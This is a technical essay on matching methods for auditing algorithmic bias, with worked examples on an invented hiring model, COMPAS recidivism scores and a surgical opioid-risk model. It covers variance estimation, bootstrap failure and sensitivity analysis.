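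Reuse is also the only way to match everyone when the group of interest is larger than the comparison group. *Demystifying Statistical Matching Algorithms for Big Data* (2023) points out that matching without replacement would then leave some members unmatched and so change the quantity being estimated. Austin and Cafri (2020), in *Variance estimation when using propensity-score matching with replacement*, call the resulting error "bias due to incomplete matching". The unmatched members tend to have high propensity scores.

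### An invented audit of twelve people

Suppose a hiring model gives each of twelve applicants a score between 0 and 1. Six belong to the group of interest (M1 to M6) and six do not (C1 to C6). The only covariate is years of work experience.

| Member | Experience | Score | Outsider | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 10 | 0.40 | C1 | 13 | 0.60 |
| M2 | 11 | 0.42 | C2 | 21 | 0.62 |
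| M3 | 12 | 0.45 | C3 | 22 | 0.63 |
| M4 | 13 | 0.47 | C4 | 29 | 0.76 |
| M5 | 20 | 0.60 | C5 | 35 | 0.80 |
| M6 | 30 | 0.75 | C6 | 40 | 0.85 |

The members average a score of 0.515 and the outsiders 0.710, a raw gap of −0.195. The outsiders also average 10.67 more years of experience, so part of the gap may be due to experience rather than group membership.

With replacement, each member goes to the nearest outsider:

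| Member | Comparator | Distance in years | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | C1 | 3 | −0.20 |
| M2 | C1 | 2 | −0.18 |
| M3 | C1 | 1 | −0.15 |
| M4 | C1 | 0 | −0.13 |
| M5 | C2 | 1 | −0.02 |
| M6 | C4 | 1 | −0.01 |

The differences add up to −0.69, so the matched gap is −0.69/6 = −0.115. The mean distance is 8/6 = 1.33 years. Matching also brought the standardised mean difference in experience from −1.38 to −0.13.

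Matching six members without replacement requires six comparators, and the comparison group has exactly six people, so all of them are used. The matched gap is therefore the difference between the two group means, −0.195, however the pairs are formed. Even the best possible pairing has a mean distance of 10.67 years. Matching has made the two groups no more comparable, though an auditor who saw only a list of the six pairs might not notice.

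A caliper of five years would prevent the bad pairs, but the result would then depend on the order of matching. If the auditor works down the list and matches M1 to C1, then M2, M3 and M4 have no comparator left within five years and drop out. The gap among the three remaining pairs is −0.077. If the auditor works up the list, M4 gets C1 and the gap is −0.053. The remaining members and comparators then have the same average experience, 21 years, which is better balance than matching with replacement achieved. That balance comes from discarding the three least experienced members, who are half of the group of interest.

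This may help explain a result that seems to contradict the usual argument for reusing comparators. *Demystifying Statistical Matching Algorithms for Big Data* cites simulations in which one-to-one matching without replacement usually left a smaller difference in covariate means than matching with replacement. Comparing the two methods this way is fair only if both keep the same members.

Matching with replacement keeps all six members and gives them close comparators, but four of the six pairs use C1. Suppose C1's score had been 0.50 instead of 0.60, perhaps because of something on the application that the auditor didn't record. The four differences that involve C1 would each shrink by 0.10, and the matched gap would move to about −0.048, less than half its former size. Without replacement, the same change would move the gap only from −0.195 to −0.178.

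### The effective number of comparators

Let Kⱼ be the number of pairs in which comparator j appears. The effective number of comparators is

(Σ Kⱼ)² / Σ Kⱼ².

In the invented audit, the three comparators are used 4, 1 and 1 times, so the effective number is 6²/(16 + 1 + 1) = 36/18 = 2. The comparators therefore add as much uncertainty to the matched gap as two outsiders used equally often would. The effective number equals the number of pairs when each comparator appears once, and falls to 1 when all members share one comparator, however many members there are.

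Meng, Smith and Miratrix (2025), in *Variance estimation after matching or re-weighting*, show how this number enters the standard error. Suppose the scores of people with the same covariates vary around their average with variance σ², in both groups. For n members, the variance that this random variation gives the matched gap is

σ² (1/n + 1/effective number of comparators).

The second term comes from counting how often each comparator is used. C1's score enters four of the six differences, so anything unusual about it has a weight of 4/6 in the average and adds 16σ²/36 to the variance. C2 and C4 are used once each and add σ²/36 each. The total is 18σ²/36, or σ²/2. Six different comparators would have added 6σ²/36, or σ²/6.

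An auditor who treats the six pairs as independent therefore understates the comparators' part of the variance by a factor of 3. The members' part is σ²/6 either way. The variance of the whole gap is 2σ²/3, but the auditor calculates σ²/3, so the reported standard error is too small by a factor of √2.

The effective number measures only how unevenly an audit uses its comparators. It does not reflect how far away they are, and it treats distinct comparators as independent. Two neighbouring villages that share a power line count as two, although they provide less information than two villages in different districts.

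### Abadie and Imbens's variance

Researchers used matching for decades before anyone worked out how its estimates behave in large samples. Abadie and Imbens (2006), in *Large Sample Properties of Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects*, supplied the theory. Their variance estimator does not require the scores of different people to be equally variable. For one comparator per member, in the form given by Meng and colleagues, it is

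(1/n²) [ Σ σ̂ᵢ² + Σ Kⱼ² σ̂ⱼ² ],

where the first sum runs over members and the second over comparators. The count Kⱼ is squared for the reason given above. If each member has M comparators instead of one, Kⱼ/M takes the place of Kⱼ.

The auditor still needs σ̂ᵢ², an estimate of how much a person's score might have differed given the same covariates. Abadie and Imbens obtain it by matching again, this time within each group. With one neighbour, σ̂ᵢ² is half the squared difference between a person's score and that of the most similar person in the same group. The squared difference is halved because the difference between two independent scores has twice the variance of a single score.

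The second round of matching can fail in a small group. In the invented audit, M6's closest match among the other members is M5, who has ten years less experience. Their scores differ by 0.15, mostly because the model gives higher scores for more experience, but the formula counts the whole difference as random variation. M5 and M6 together account for about 95% of the members' part of the variance. Meng and colleagues point out that good matches within the treated group become hard to find when that group is small or varied.

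They avoid the problem by estimating σ² from the spread of scores among comparators matched to the same member. This requires some members to have at least two comparators, so it does not work when each member is matched to a single nearest neighbour. It also ignores variation in the members' own scores, which Meng and colleagues consider a minor loss when the treated group is small.

If the audit is meant to cover future applicants as well as the people in the data, the variance must also include the variance of the gap across covariate values, divided by n. This term is needed because the gap may be larger for some kinds of people than for others, and another sample of members would contain a different mixture of them. An auditor who has the records of every member and asks only how the model treated those people can leave it out.

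The propensity score is itself an estimate, which also affects the standard error. Abadie and Imbens (2016), in *Matching on the Estimated Propensity Score*, proved that estimating the score first changes the large-sample distribution of the matching estimate, and derived corrections to the variance. A standard error that treats the estimated scores as known is therefore not quite right, even if it accounts correctly for reused comparators.

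### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

The bootstrap is a common way to estimate a standard error when no formula is available. The auditor draws many samples with replacement from the original data, repeats the whole analysis on each one, and uses the spread of the estimates as the standard error. *Matching Methods* recommends the bootstrap on the grounds that matching has no closed-form standard error, although Abadie and Imbens had published one in 2006.

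In *On the Failure of the Bootstrap for Matching Estimators*, Abadie and Imbens (2008) proved that the standard bootstrap is in general not valid for matching with replacement. Their proof covers even the simplest case, with one continuous covariate and no bias in large samples. In the working-paper version, they attribute the failure to the extreme non-smoothness of nearest-neighbour matching. A tiny change in the data can switch a member from one comparator to another.

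In the invented audit, if the auditor resamples six outsiders from the original six, C1 is missing from about a third of the new samples, and M1 to M4 then have to take comparators at least eight years away. In other samples C1 appears twice, so the four members have two identical nearest neighbours, which would almost never happen in fresh data with a continuous covariate. The pattern of reuse in the resamples therefore differs from the one new applicants would produce. This difference persists with more data because any given outsider is still missing from about 37% of the resamples in a large sample.

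The proof doesn't establish how large the error is in a given audit, and in practice it may be small. Greifer (2025), in *Estimating Effects After Matching*, the guide to the widely used software package MatchIt, cites simulations in which the ordinary bootstrap performed adequately after matching with replacement. Its intervals were generally slightly too wide, which is safer than too narrow. Lin and Han (2024), in *On the consistency of bootstrap for matching estimators*, proved that the ordinary bootstrap works if the number of comparators per member grows with the sample, but this result doesn't apply to an audit that uses one comparator per member.

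Other versions of the bootstrap also have weaknesses. Meng and colleagues tested a wild bootstrap, which corrects the estimate for imperfect matches before resampling and is provably valid in large samples. They simulated about 50 treated and 50 untreated cases and matched each treated case with its eight nearest neighbours, so the average untreated case appeared in eight matched sets. The wild bootstrap's intervals were meant to contain the true effect 95% of the time but did so only 61% of the time. Meng and colleagues' own intervals contained it 97% of the time and were twice as long. The simulation had only 100 runs, so the 61% could be off by ten points, but chance does not explain a 34-point shortfall.

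In a design with 25 treated and 1,000 untreated cases, few comparators were shared and the wild bootstrap's coverage returned to 95%. In a third simulation, with moderate reuse, its coverage was between 91% and 93%. The bootstrap may therefore be acceptable for an audit with little reuse, but an audit with heavy reuse needs a standard error that accounts for how many times each comparator is used.

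### Bias from several covariates

All these standard errors describe variation around whatever value the matching procedure tends to produce. If matches are inexact, that value differs from the true average effect. Abadie and Imbens found that the resulting bias can shrink very slowly as the audit grows. With k continuous covariates, Meng and colleagues give its size as of order

n^(−1/k),

whereas the standard error shrinks like n^(−1/2). With one covariate the bias disappears faster than the standard error and soon becomes negligible. With three or more it disappears more slowly, because people who are close on one covariate are usually far apart on another.

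With five matching variables, as in the village audit, an auditor needs 32 times as many members to halve the bias, and the same increase cuts the standard error to less than a fifth. A very large audit can therefore produce a narrow interval around the wrong value. Reusing comparators makes the matches as close as the data allow, but some members may still have no close match. In the invented audit, no outsider has less than 13 years' experience, so M1, M2 and M3 are all matched to outsiders more experienced than they are.

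Matching on the propensity score avoids the slow rate because it reduces the k covariates to one number. The auditor can also correct for the remaining mismatch by using a regression to predict how much of each difference in score comes from the difference in covariates, as Abadie and Imbens proposed in 2011. Among the six outsiders, a straight line fitted to the scores rises by about 0.0104 per year of experience. The members average one year less experience than their comparators, so the corrected gap is −0.115 + 0.010 = −0.105.

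The correction adjusts for distance, but the estimate still depends on C1. If the auditor instead compares each member with the value on the line, which uses all six outsiders, the gap is −0.084. Most of the difference arises because C1's score is 0.03 above the line and C1 has four sixths of the weight. However, the regression assumes that the line continues below 13 years, where there are no data on outsiders.

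### Remedies and their limits

Some remedies keep the matches and correct the standard error, while others change the matches to reduce reuse.

The simplest correction is for the auditor to list C1 once with a frequency weight of 4, rather than four times. This gives the right matched gap, −0.115, but the standard error will still be too small if the software treats the weight as four separate people. Greifer therefore advises combining the weights with robust standard errors, which multiply each person's squared deviation by the square of the weight, so the same Kⱼ² appears as in Abadie and Imbens's formula.

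Clustering specifies which observations belong together. The paired t-test on the six differences in the invented audit treats the pairs as independent, as the village audit's t-tests did. It gives a standard error of 0.033 and a t-statistic of −3.5, which is significant at the usual 5% level. If the auditor puts the four pairs that share C1 into one cluster, the standard error rises to 0.050 and the t-statistic shrinks to −2.3. With only three clusters, the t-statistic's absolute value must exceed 4.3, so the result is no longer significant. Three clusters are too few for any such test to be reliable, and the gap may be real, but the data can't establish it.

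Austin and Cafri cluster in two ways at once, because matching with replacement creates two kinds of correlation. People in the same pair resemble one another, and the same comparator recurs in different pairs. They calculate one variance that allows for correlation within pairs (V₁), a second that allows for repeated appearances of the same person (V₂), and a third that treats every row of the matched data as independent (V₃). Apart from small-sample corrections, the result is

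V₁ + V₂ − V₃.

The subtraction removes the variation that the first two terms both count. Austin and Cafri developed the method for survival times, such as how long patients live after a heart attack. Greifer shows how to apply it to other outcomes, but notes that researchers have studied its performance only for survival. According to Greifer, Austin and Cafri found in simulations that the simpler robust standard error was sufficient when fewer than 30% of cases were treated, but could be too small above that.

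The matching-specific formula of Abadie and Imbens has a firmer theoretical basis but needs a reasonably large sample. In the simulations of *Oversampling and replacement strategies in propensity score matching*, a review concerned with small clinical studies, the formula gave confidence intervals with correct coverage in almost all large-sample scenarios. Coverage worsened in smaller samples when each treated case had more matches or when treated cases outnumbered untreated ones. Standard errors that ignored replacement performed worst when treated cases outnumbered untreated ones, which makes reusing untreated cases unavoidable.

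An auditor can instead change the matching. The table applies the main options to the twelve applicants.

| Method | Matched gap | Mean distance in years | Effective number of comparators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, unlimited reuse | −0.115 | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| Nearest neighbour, at most two uses each | −0.123 | 4.17 | 3.6 |
| Two nearest neighbours, unlimited reuse | −0.126 | 4.42 | 3.3 |
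| Full matching | −0.123 | 2.14 | 2.1 |
| No reuse | −0.195 | 10.67 | 6.0 |

With a cap on reuse, which MatchIt offers as an option, two of the four least experienced members move from C1 to C2. The effective number of comparators rises from 2 to 3.6, but the mean distance triples. Once the cap takes effect, the order of matching can matter again. No general rule sets the right cap, but the auditor should choose it, like the rest of the design, before seeing the scores.

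Matching each member to several neighbours is another way to spread the weight, but it also uses less similar comparators. In the example, M1 to M4 now depend equally on C1 and C2. C2 is also matched to M5, while M6 has its own pair of comparators, so C2 replaces C1 as the most heavily weighted comparator.

Full matching puts every person into a set with at least one member and at least one outsider, and chooses the sets to minimise the distances within them. Here the sets are M1 to M4 with C1, M5 with C2 and C3, and M6 with C4, C5 and C6. Stuart cites a study of coaching for a college entrance test in which full matching reduced the difference in propensity scores from 1.1 standard deviations to between 0.01 and 0.02. Full matching also keeps every outsider in the analysis, which can make the comparison seem to contain more information than it does. All six outsiders appear in the sets above,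 but C1 is still the only comparator for four members, so the effective number of outsiders is only 2.1. Full matching can include a limit on the ratio of members to outsiders in a set, which has the same advantages and disadvantages as a cap on reuse.

Stuart advises monitoring how often each comparator is used, whichever method an auditor chooses. A useful report would include the number of distinct comparators, the largest number of times any one is used, the share of pairs that involve the few most-used comparators, and the effective number of comparators. The invented audit has three comparators, the most-used of which appears in four pairs (67%), and the effective number is 2. These figures help readers judge whether thousands of pairs provide thousands of comparisons or only a few dozen.

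Repeating the audit without the most-used comparator also helps, provided the auditor checks the distances again. In the example, removing C1 raises the mean distance from 1.33 to 6.67 years, because M1 to M4 are now matched to C2, who has between eight and eleven more years of experience than they do. The matched gap moves only from −0.115 to −0.128, but with such distant matches, this small change is weak evidence that the result is robust.

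## COMPAS: one recidivism score under four matching rules

In the invented hiring audit, every matching rule gave a negative gap. *Algorithmic Bias in Recidivism Prediction* (Khademi and Honavar, 2020) applied four matching rules to COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The gap was statistically significant under only two of the rules.

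Northpointe (now Equivant), the maker of COMPAS, calculates the scores from a questionnaire that most defendants answer on arrival in jail. Each score runs from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, an American news organisation, obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, and linked them to criminal records. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) credits the investigation with helping to propel research into algorithmic fairness. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

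ProPublica also ran a logistic regression on a separate COMPAS score for violent crime, controlling for age, sex, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person went on to reoffend. The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.659, so their odds of a medium or high score were exp(0.659) = 1.93 times those of white defendants. ProPublica reported this as "77 percent more likely", which is lower than 93% because it compares probabilities instead of odds. The predicted chance of a medium or high score was 9.6% for the regression's baseline defendant, a white man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, and 17% for a Black man of the same age group and record.

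### The criterion and the four rules

Khademi and Honavar used FACT ("fair on average causal effect on the treated"), a criterion that Khademi and colleagues had proposed a year earlier. It requires the average effect on the group of interest to be zero. FACE is the version for the whole population. In the COMPAS audit, A = 1 for Black defendants and 0 for white ones, and Y = 1 if COMPAS predicted that the person would reoffend. An algorithm could meet the FACT criterion while raising some Black defendants' scores and lowering others' because of their race, as long as the effects averaged to zero.

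After matching, Khademi and Honavar estimated the effect with a weighted logistic regression on the matched defendants:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = δ + γA + θᵀX,

where p is the probability that COMPAS predicts reoffending and X contains the covariates. (They print the equation without the logarithm but interpret γ as a difference in log-odds.) If γ is zero, matched Black and white defendants have the same odds of such a prediction.

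All four rules use a propensity score on the log-odds scale and discard people whose scores are outside the other group's range. The first is nearest-neighbour matching with replacement, and the second adds a caliper of 0.25 standard deviations of the score. The third matches each Black defendant to the person within that caliper at the smallest Mahalanobis distance, and the fourth is full matching.

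### Four estimates from the same defendants

The data were the 3,373 Black and white defendants in ProPublica's file on violent crime. Every matching rule kept 1,893 Black defendants. The odds ratios and 95% intervals below are calculated from the published estimates and standard errors.

| Rule | White defendants used | Imbalance in propensity score | γ | Standard error | p | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
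|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 780 | 0.0002 | 0.734 | 0.258 | 0.004 | 2.08 (1.26 to 3.45) |
| Nearest neighbour, caliper | 910 | 0.0123 | 0.251 | 0.222 | 0.257 | 1.29 (0.83 to 1.99) |
| Mahalanobis within caliper | 852 | 0.0073 | 0.331 | 0.292 | 0.253 | 1.39 (0.79 to 2.47) |
| Full matching | 1,447 | 0.0002 | 0.624 | 0.223 | 0.005 | 1.87 (1.21 to 2.89) |

Khademi and Honavar concluded that the data offer strong evidence of racial bias. They relied on the two significant results, especially the one from full matching, because that method used the most people and had the lowest imbalance.

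The four results conflict less than their p-values suggest. All the estimates are positive, and any odds ratio between 1.26 and 1.99 lies inside all four intervals, so a single moderate effect would be compatible with every rule. But the estimates come from almost the same people and should therefore differ less than estimates from four separate studies. A fall from 0.734 to 0.251 after the addition of a caliper needs an explanation. (The standard errors may also be too small, since the average white defendant in the first row served in 2.4 pairs.)

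Full matching is the best of the four on the published evidence. Its odds ratio of 1.87 is close to ProPublica's 1.93, but this is weak confirmation because both analyses used nearly all the same Black and white defendants. Khademi and Honavar report imbalance only for the propensity score, not for individual covariates. Balance on age matters most. In ProPublica's regression, being under 25 multiplied the odds of a higher violence score by 23, so even a small difference in the share of young people between the matched groups could shift an estimate if the final regression did not adjust for age properly.

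The paper also doesn't list the covariates, which makes the result harder to interpret. ProPublica's file contains criminal records but not the full set of questionnaire answers. Unless race is an input to COMPAS, the matched gap has to come from answers the auditors didn't have or from inexact matches. An odds ratio of 1.87 is therefore evidence that Black defendants get higher scores than white defendants who look similar in the file. It doesn't establish that the software uses race, or that the missing answers are irrelevant to risk.

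### What the caliper did

Both caliper rules kept all 1,893 Black defendants and used more white defendants than plain nearest-neighbour matching did. These counts, from Khademi and Honavar's own table, contradict their speculation that the two rules gave no significant result because the caliper discarded important cases.

The first two rows should be almost identical. If every Black defendant has at least one white defendant within the caliper, the nearest white defendant is within it too, so choosing the nearest person within the caliper gives the same match as choosing the nearest person overall. Ties could change some pairs, but people with tied scores are equally close, so ties could not have raised the imbalance from 0.0002 to 0.0123.

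The software provides a likely explanation. Khademi and Honavar used version 3.0.2 of the matching package *MatchIt*. According to its manual (Ho, Imai and colleagues, 2011), when a caliper is set, the program picks a comparator at random from those inside it. A later release switched to picking the nearest one, according to the change log. That release refers to an article from 2020, and Khademi and colleagues were already using version 3.0.2 in 2019, so that version almost certainly drew comparators at random.

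Random draws would explain both the higher imbalance and the larger number of white defendants, because Black defendants with the same nearest neighbour would often get different matches. The same pattern appears in all three data sets that Khademi and colleagues analysed in 2019. In each, adding the caliper increased the number of comparators by between 7% and 8% and made the imbalance at least seven times as large.

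The second row is therefore best read as nearest-neighbour matching with added noise. Another run could have given a noticeably different estimate. Even the first row may depend on chance, because older versions of MatchIt also broke ties at random, and ties are common when the covariates are categories such as sex and type of charge. An auditor using such software should repeat the matching many times and report the spread of the estimates.

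The Mahalanobis result is harder to dismiss, because that rule chooses people inside the caliper by how similar their covariates are. But the result has the largest standard error of the four, and its interval easily includes the estimate from full matching.

### Rosenbaum's sensitivity analysis

All four estimates assume that no unrecorded factor is related to both race and the COMPAS prediction. Khademi and Honavar assessed how badly this assumption would have to fail before a finding disappeared, using a method that the statistician Paul Rosenbaum introduced in 1987.

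Take a pair with identical covariates, one Black and one white. If no hidden factor is at work, each person was equally likely to be the Black member of the pair. Rosenbaum's model allows a hidden factor to make the odds of membership differ between the two people by at most a factor Γ (gamma). The probability that a particular one of them is the member then lies between

1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ).

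With Γ = 1 the probability is one half, as in a randomised experiment. With Γ = 2 it can range from one third to two thirds, and with Γ = 9 from 10% to 90%.

For a yes-or-no result, only the pairs in which the two people got different results are informative. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the member received a prediction of reoffending, and c the number in which only the comparator did. Under the hypothesis that membership affects nobody, the largest one-sided p-value that a hidden factor of strength Γ could produce is

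Pr( Binomial(b + c, Γ/(1 + Γ)) ≥ b ).

With Γ = 1, this is McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no data. The researcher then raises Γ until the worst-case p-value exceeds 0.05. *Sharpening the Rosenbaum Sensitivity Bounds to Address Concerns About Interactions* (2020) calls that Γ the sensitivity value.

Lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison describe a study of smoking with 36,975 pairs. In 110 pairs only the smoker had lung cancer, and in 12 only the non-smoker did. The worst-case p-value is 0.002 at Γ = 4, 0.023 at Γ = 5 and 0.052 at Γ = 5.5, so it stays below 0.05 until Γ reaches about 5.5. According to the notes, a hidden factor would have to multiply both the odds of smoking and the odds of lung cancer by 9.9 to produce a Γ of 5.

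Propensity-score audits often fail to meet the method's conditions. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains the method for exactly matched pairs, but pairs matched on a propensity score usually aren't exact matches. The book also says that the method works best for the hypothesis that the treatment affects no individual. That hypothesis is stricter than FACT, which requires only that individual effects average to zero.

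### Robustness up to a gamma of 9

Khademi and Honavar raised Γ from 1 to 10 and reported that their estimates were robust up to 9 for nearest-neighbour matching, 7.5 with the caliper, 8 for Mahalanobis matching and 5.5 for full matching. They concluded that their findings withstand unrecorded factors. These values are too high to be consistent with the estimates.

For the worst-case p-value to stay below 0.05, b/c must exceed Γ. Otherwise a hidden factor of that strength alone could produce the observed split. Robustness at Γ = 9 therefore requires more than nine pairs in which only the Black defendant received the adverse prediction for every pair in which only the white defendant did. Even the smoking study, where the ratio was 9.2, lost significance at Γ = 5.5. The largest odds ratio in the COMPAS audit was 2.08. That figure comes from a regression and need not equal b/c exactly, but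 it is far below 9.

If, for example, 600 of the 1,893 pairs had different results and split 400 to 200, the worst-case p-value would pass 0.05 at a Γ of just over 1.7. By the formula in the Wisconsin notes, a hidden factor would reach roughly that level if it tripled both the odds of being Black and the odds of an adverse prediction. An unrecorded questionnaire answer might plausibly have effects that large.

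The values of 7.5 and 8 are even stranger, because they belong to the two estimates that were not significant. Their p-values were already about 0.25 with no hidden bias. Raising Γ can only increase the worst-case p-value, so it stays above 0.05 and there is no sensitivity value to report.

"Robust" could instead mean that no modest hidden factor was concealing a real gap. To test this, the auditor replaces Γ/(1 + Γ) in the formula with 1/(1 + Γ) and finds the smallest Γ that brings the p-value below 0.05. If the 600 pairs had split 314 to 286, for a two-sided p-value of about 0.27, a Γ of only 1.05 would bring the one-sided value below 0.05. Even a weak factor could therefore conceal a gap, so an estimate like theirs could not be robust up to 7.5 on this reading either.

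The source of the published values is unclear. Khademi and Honavar used the R package rbounds but do not report which of its tests they ran or how many pairs had different results. According to the manual for a slightly later version, *Package 'rbounds'* (Keele, 2022), the test for yes-or-no results takes only the counts b and c. It does not use the regression estimate, so its result applies to a different calculation from the one in the table. The package's other tests for matched data need pairs or sets of equal size, whereas full matching produces sets of varying size.

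Even a correctly calculated Γ of 9 would be less reassuring in an audit of race than in a study of smoking, because American neighbourhoods are segregated. The odds that a defendant is Black are 9 to 1 in a neighbourhood where 90% of defendants are Black, and 1 to 1 in an evenly mixed one. If the covariates omit neighbourhood, two matched defendants from these places already differ by a factor of 9 in their odds of being Black. Neighbourhood could then account for the finding if the questionnaire contained items closely related to where people live.

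### Incomes and arrests

Khademi and colleagues had tested the criterion in 2019 on one artificial data set and two real ones. They also tried exact matching, which found no pairs in any of the three. The artificial data contained 1,000 cases in which group membership had no effect, and all the estimates came out at about 10⁻¹⁷, effectively zero. The test was undemanding because the outcome was a linear function of the covariates with no random variation, so the final regression would have recovered the right answer however bad the matches were. Two of the four estimates were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.002 and 0.026, even though they were only rounding errors.

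The first real data set was Adult, a collection of American census records often used to test machine-learning methods. Khademi and colleagues compared women with men on whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The four matching rules gave similar estimates. Women's odds of earning that much were 0.56 times those of matched men with full matching, and between 0.52 and 0.56 times with the other rules.

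The rules can agree even when the groups are not comparable. Before matching, the average propensity scores of women and men were 3.35 standard deviations apart, so the covariates predicted sex very well. This is probably partly because the Adult data record whether someone is a husband or a wife. A married woman cannot be matched to a man who is also a wife, and women without a match are left out of the comparison. Khademi and colleagues also note that adjusting for so many characteristics probably isolates the direct effect of sex and leaves out any effect through mediators such as occupation.

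The second data set covered New York police stops in 2014, with arrest as the outcome. Khademi and colleagues kept only the 7,593 of 45,787 records that were for white men or men listed as "Black-Hispanic". That label appears to be the police category for Hispanic people recorded as Black. If so, the sample excludes most of the Black people whom officers stopped. The gap in arrests was not significant under any of the four matching rules. The estimates of γ ranged from 0.049 to 0.324, with p-values from 0.788 down to 0.078.

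For FACE, Khademi and colleagues weighted the whole population instead of matching. Each person's weight was

Pr(A = a) / Pr(A = a | X = x),

where a is the person's own group. This gives more weight to people whose covariates are unusual for their group, so that the weighted groups resemble each other. The resulting estimate was 0.273, an odds ratio of 1.31, with a p-value of 0.030.

Khademi and colleagues suggest that the results differ because FACE covers everyone and FACT only the group of interest. An invented example from Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, illustrates how large that difference can be. An algorithm fires teachers, and the group of interest consists of those whose classes started the year with low scores. In low-income areas it fires 1% of them and 2% of other teachers. In high-income areas it fires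 25% of them and 6.75% of the others. Half of all teachers work in each kind of area, but 80% of the group of interest work in low-income areas. Averaged over all teachers, being given a weak class raises the chance of dismissal by 8.6 percentage points. Averaged over the group of interest it raises it by only 2.9 points, because few of them work where the effect is large. (The raw gap is zero, since the algorithm fires 5.8% of both groups.)

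In New York, however, statistical noise could also account for the difference. Two of the matched estimates, 0.246 and 0.324, are about as large as the weighted one. They were not statistically significant because their standard errors were larger, at 0.160 and 0.183 compared with 0.126 for the weighted estimate. The matched results therefore don't establish either that there was a gap or that arrests were fair. Khademi and colleagues nevertheless describe the smallest matched estimate, which has a p-value of 0.788, as robust to hidden bias for all values of Γ up to 10.

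Only the COMPAS study audits an algorithm. Employers and labour markets produced the incomes in one real data set, and police officers made the arrests in the other. A gap in such data may indicate to developers what a model trained on the data would learn. Auditing an algorithm instead of human decisions changes what an auditor can do about unrecorded factors. An officer may have reacted to something that nobody wrote down, and the records also leave out everyone the police chose not to stop. COMPAS calculates its scores from answers on file, so an auditor who obtained those answers could match on them directly and would have much less need to guess at Γ.

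## Opioid risk after surgery: when a model seems better for Black patients

In *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026) audited a model their own team had built, so they had all its inputs, whereas the auditors of COMPAS lacked the questionnaire answers behind the scores. The model predicts which surgical patients at the University of Michigan will still be filling opioid prescriptions three to six months after they leave hospital. According to the University of Michigan's *New risk prediction model for opioid misuse after surgery*, it is meant to help hospitals offer high-risk patients counselling before surgery, or treatment that relies less on opioids.

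Of the 24,040 patients in the data, 89% were white and fewer than 5% were Black. The model seemed to do better for Black patients, although researchers usually expect a model to do worse for such a small group. Its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for white patients (p = 0.004). To find out why, Ladhania and colleagues used matching to compare the model's accuracy in the two groups instead of its scores.

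### Why the AUC depends on the patients

AUC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, but it has a simpler meaning. Pick at random one patient who had the outcome and one who did not. The AUC is the probability that the model gave the first patient the higher score, which *FairPOT* (2025) writes as

AUC = Pr[ f(X⁺) > f(X⁻) ],

where f is the model, X⁺ the patient with the outcome and X⁻ the patient without it. By the usual convention a tie counts as half. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every such pair correctly has an AUC of 1.

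A model can have different AUCs in two groups even if its predicted risks are equally correct for everyone. Suppose it gives each patient a risk of 10%, 50% or 90%, and these risks are exactly correct in both groups.

| | Risk 10% | Risk 50% | Risk 90% | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of interest (200 patients) | 80 | 40 | 80 | 0.88 |
| Comparison group (2,000 patients) | 200 | 1,600 | 200 | 0.64 |

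Half of each group has the outcome. In the group of interest, 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it form 10,000 pairs. The model ranks 8,064 of them correctly and ties on 1,552. Ties count as half, so the AUC is (8,064 + 776)/10,000 = 0.884. In the comparison group, most patients have the same middling risk, so the model ties on 65% of the pairs and the AUC is only 0.644.

If an auditor matches each member of the group of interest to an outsider with the same risk, the matched outsiders number 80, 40 and 80, and their expected AUC is also 0.884. The gap disappears because it came entirely from the mix of patients. Ladhania and colleagues cite the same effect in criminal justice, where risk scores had higher AUCs for women because women's crimes and sentences varied more.

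They argue that a high AUC may therefore be a bad sign for a group. A group whose patients are all at low risk is hard to rank by risk, but it is better off than a group with many high-risk patients.

### Matching test patients, or training patients too

Ladhania and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate a propensity score from gender and the predictors in two opioid models, the Michigan model and a second described below. They matched each Black patient to the white patient with the nearest score, or to the nearest two, without replacement. There were about 18 white patients for every Black patient, so they had little reason to use the same white patient twice.

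The earlier audits averaged differences between members and their comparators. An AUC cannot be broken down into differences between matched pairs, because it compares every patient who had the outcome with every patient who did not. Once matching has selected the comparators, the pairings no longer matter. This suits the propensity score, which balances groups rather than individual pairs.

The groups must also be balanced in the spread of each covariate, since two groups with the same average pain can have quite different AUCs. Ladhania and colleagues plotted the standardised mean difference for selected covariates, together with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference between two groups' cumulative distributions and so reflects differences in spread. Before matching, Black patients had a median age of 48, against 56 for white patients, and their pain away from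 the surgical site varied more. The middle half of Black patients rated it between 0 and 6 out of 10, and the middle half of white patients between 0 and 4. Balance improved after matching. Some covariate values were missing, and the researchers filled them in with predicted values. The physical-function score, for example, was missing for 20% of Black patients and 14% of white patients.

They also report that matching made the distributions of predicted risk more similar, and take this as further evidence that the matching worked. This adds little evidence, because the model calculates its predictions from the covariates they matched on.

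In the main analysis, they left the model unchanged and matched only the test patients, who had surgery after early July 2017. This audits the model that a hospital would use. In a secondary analysis, they also matched the training patients and retrained the model. The retrained model learned from far fewer white patients, which tests whether the gap depends on what the original model learned from mostly white data.

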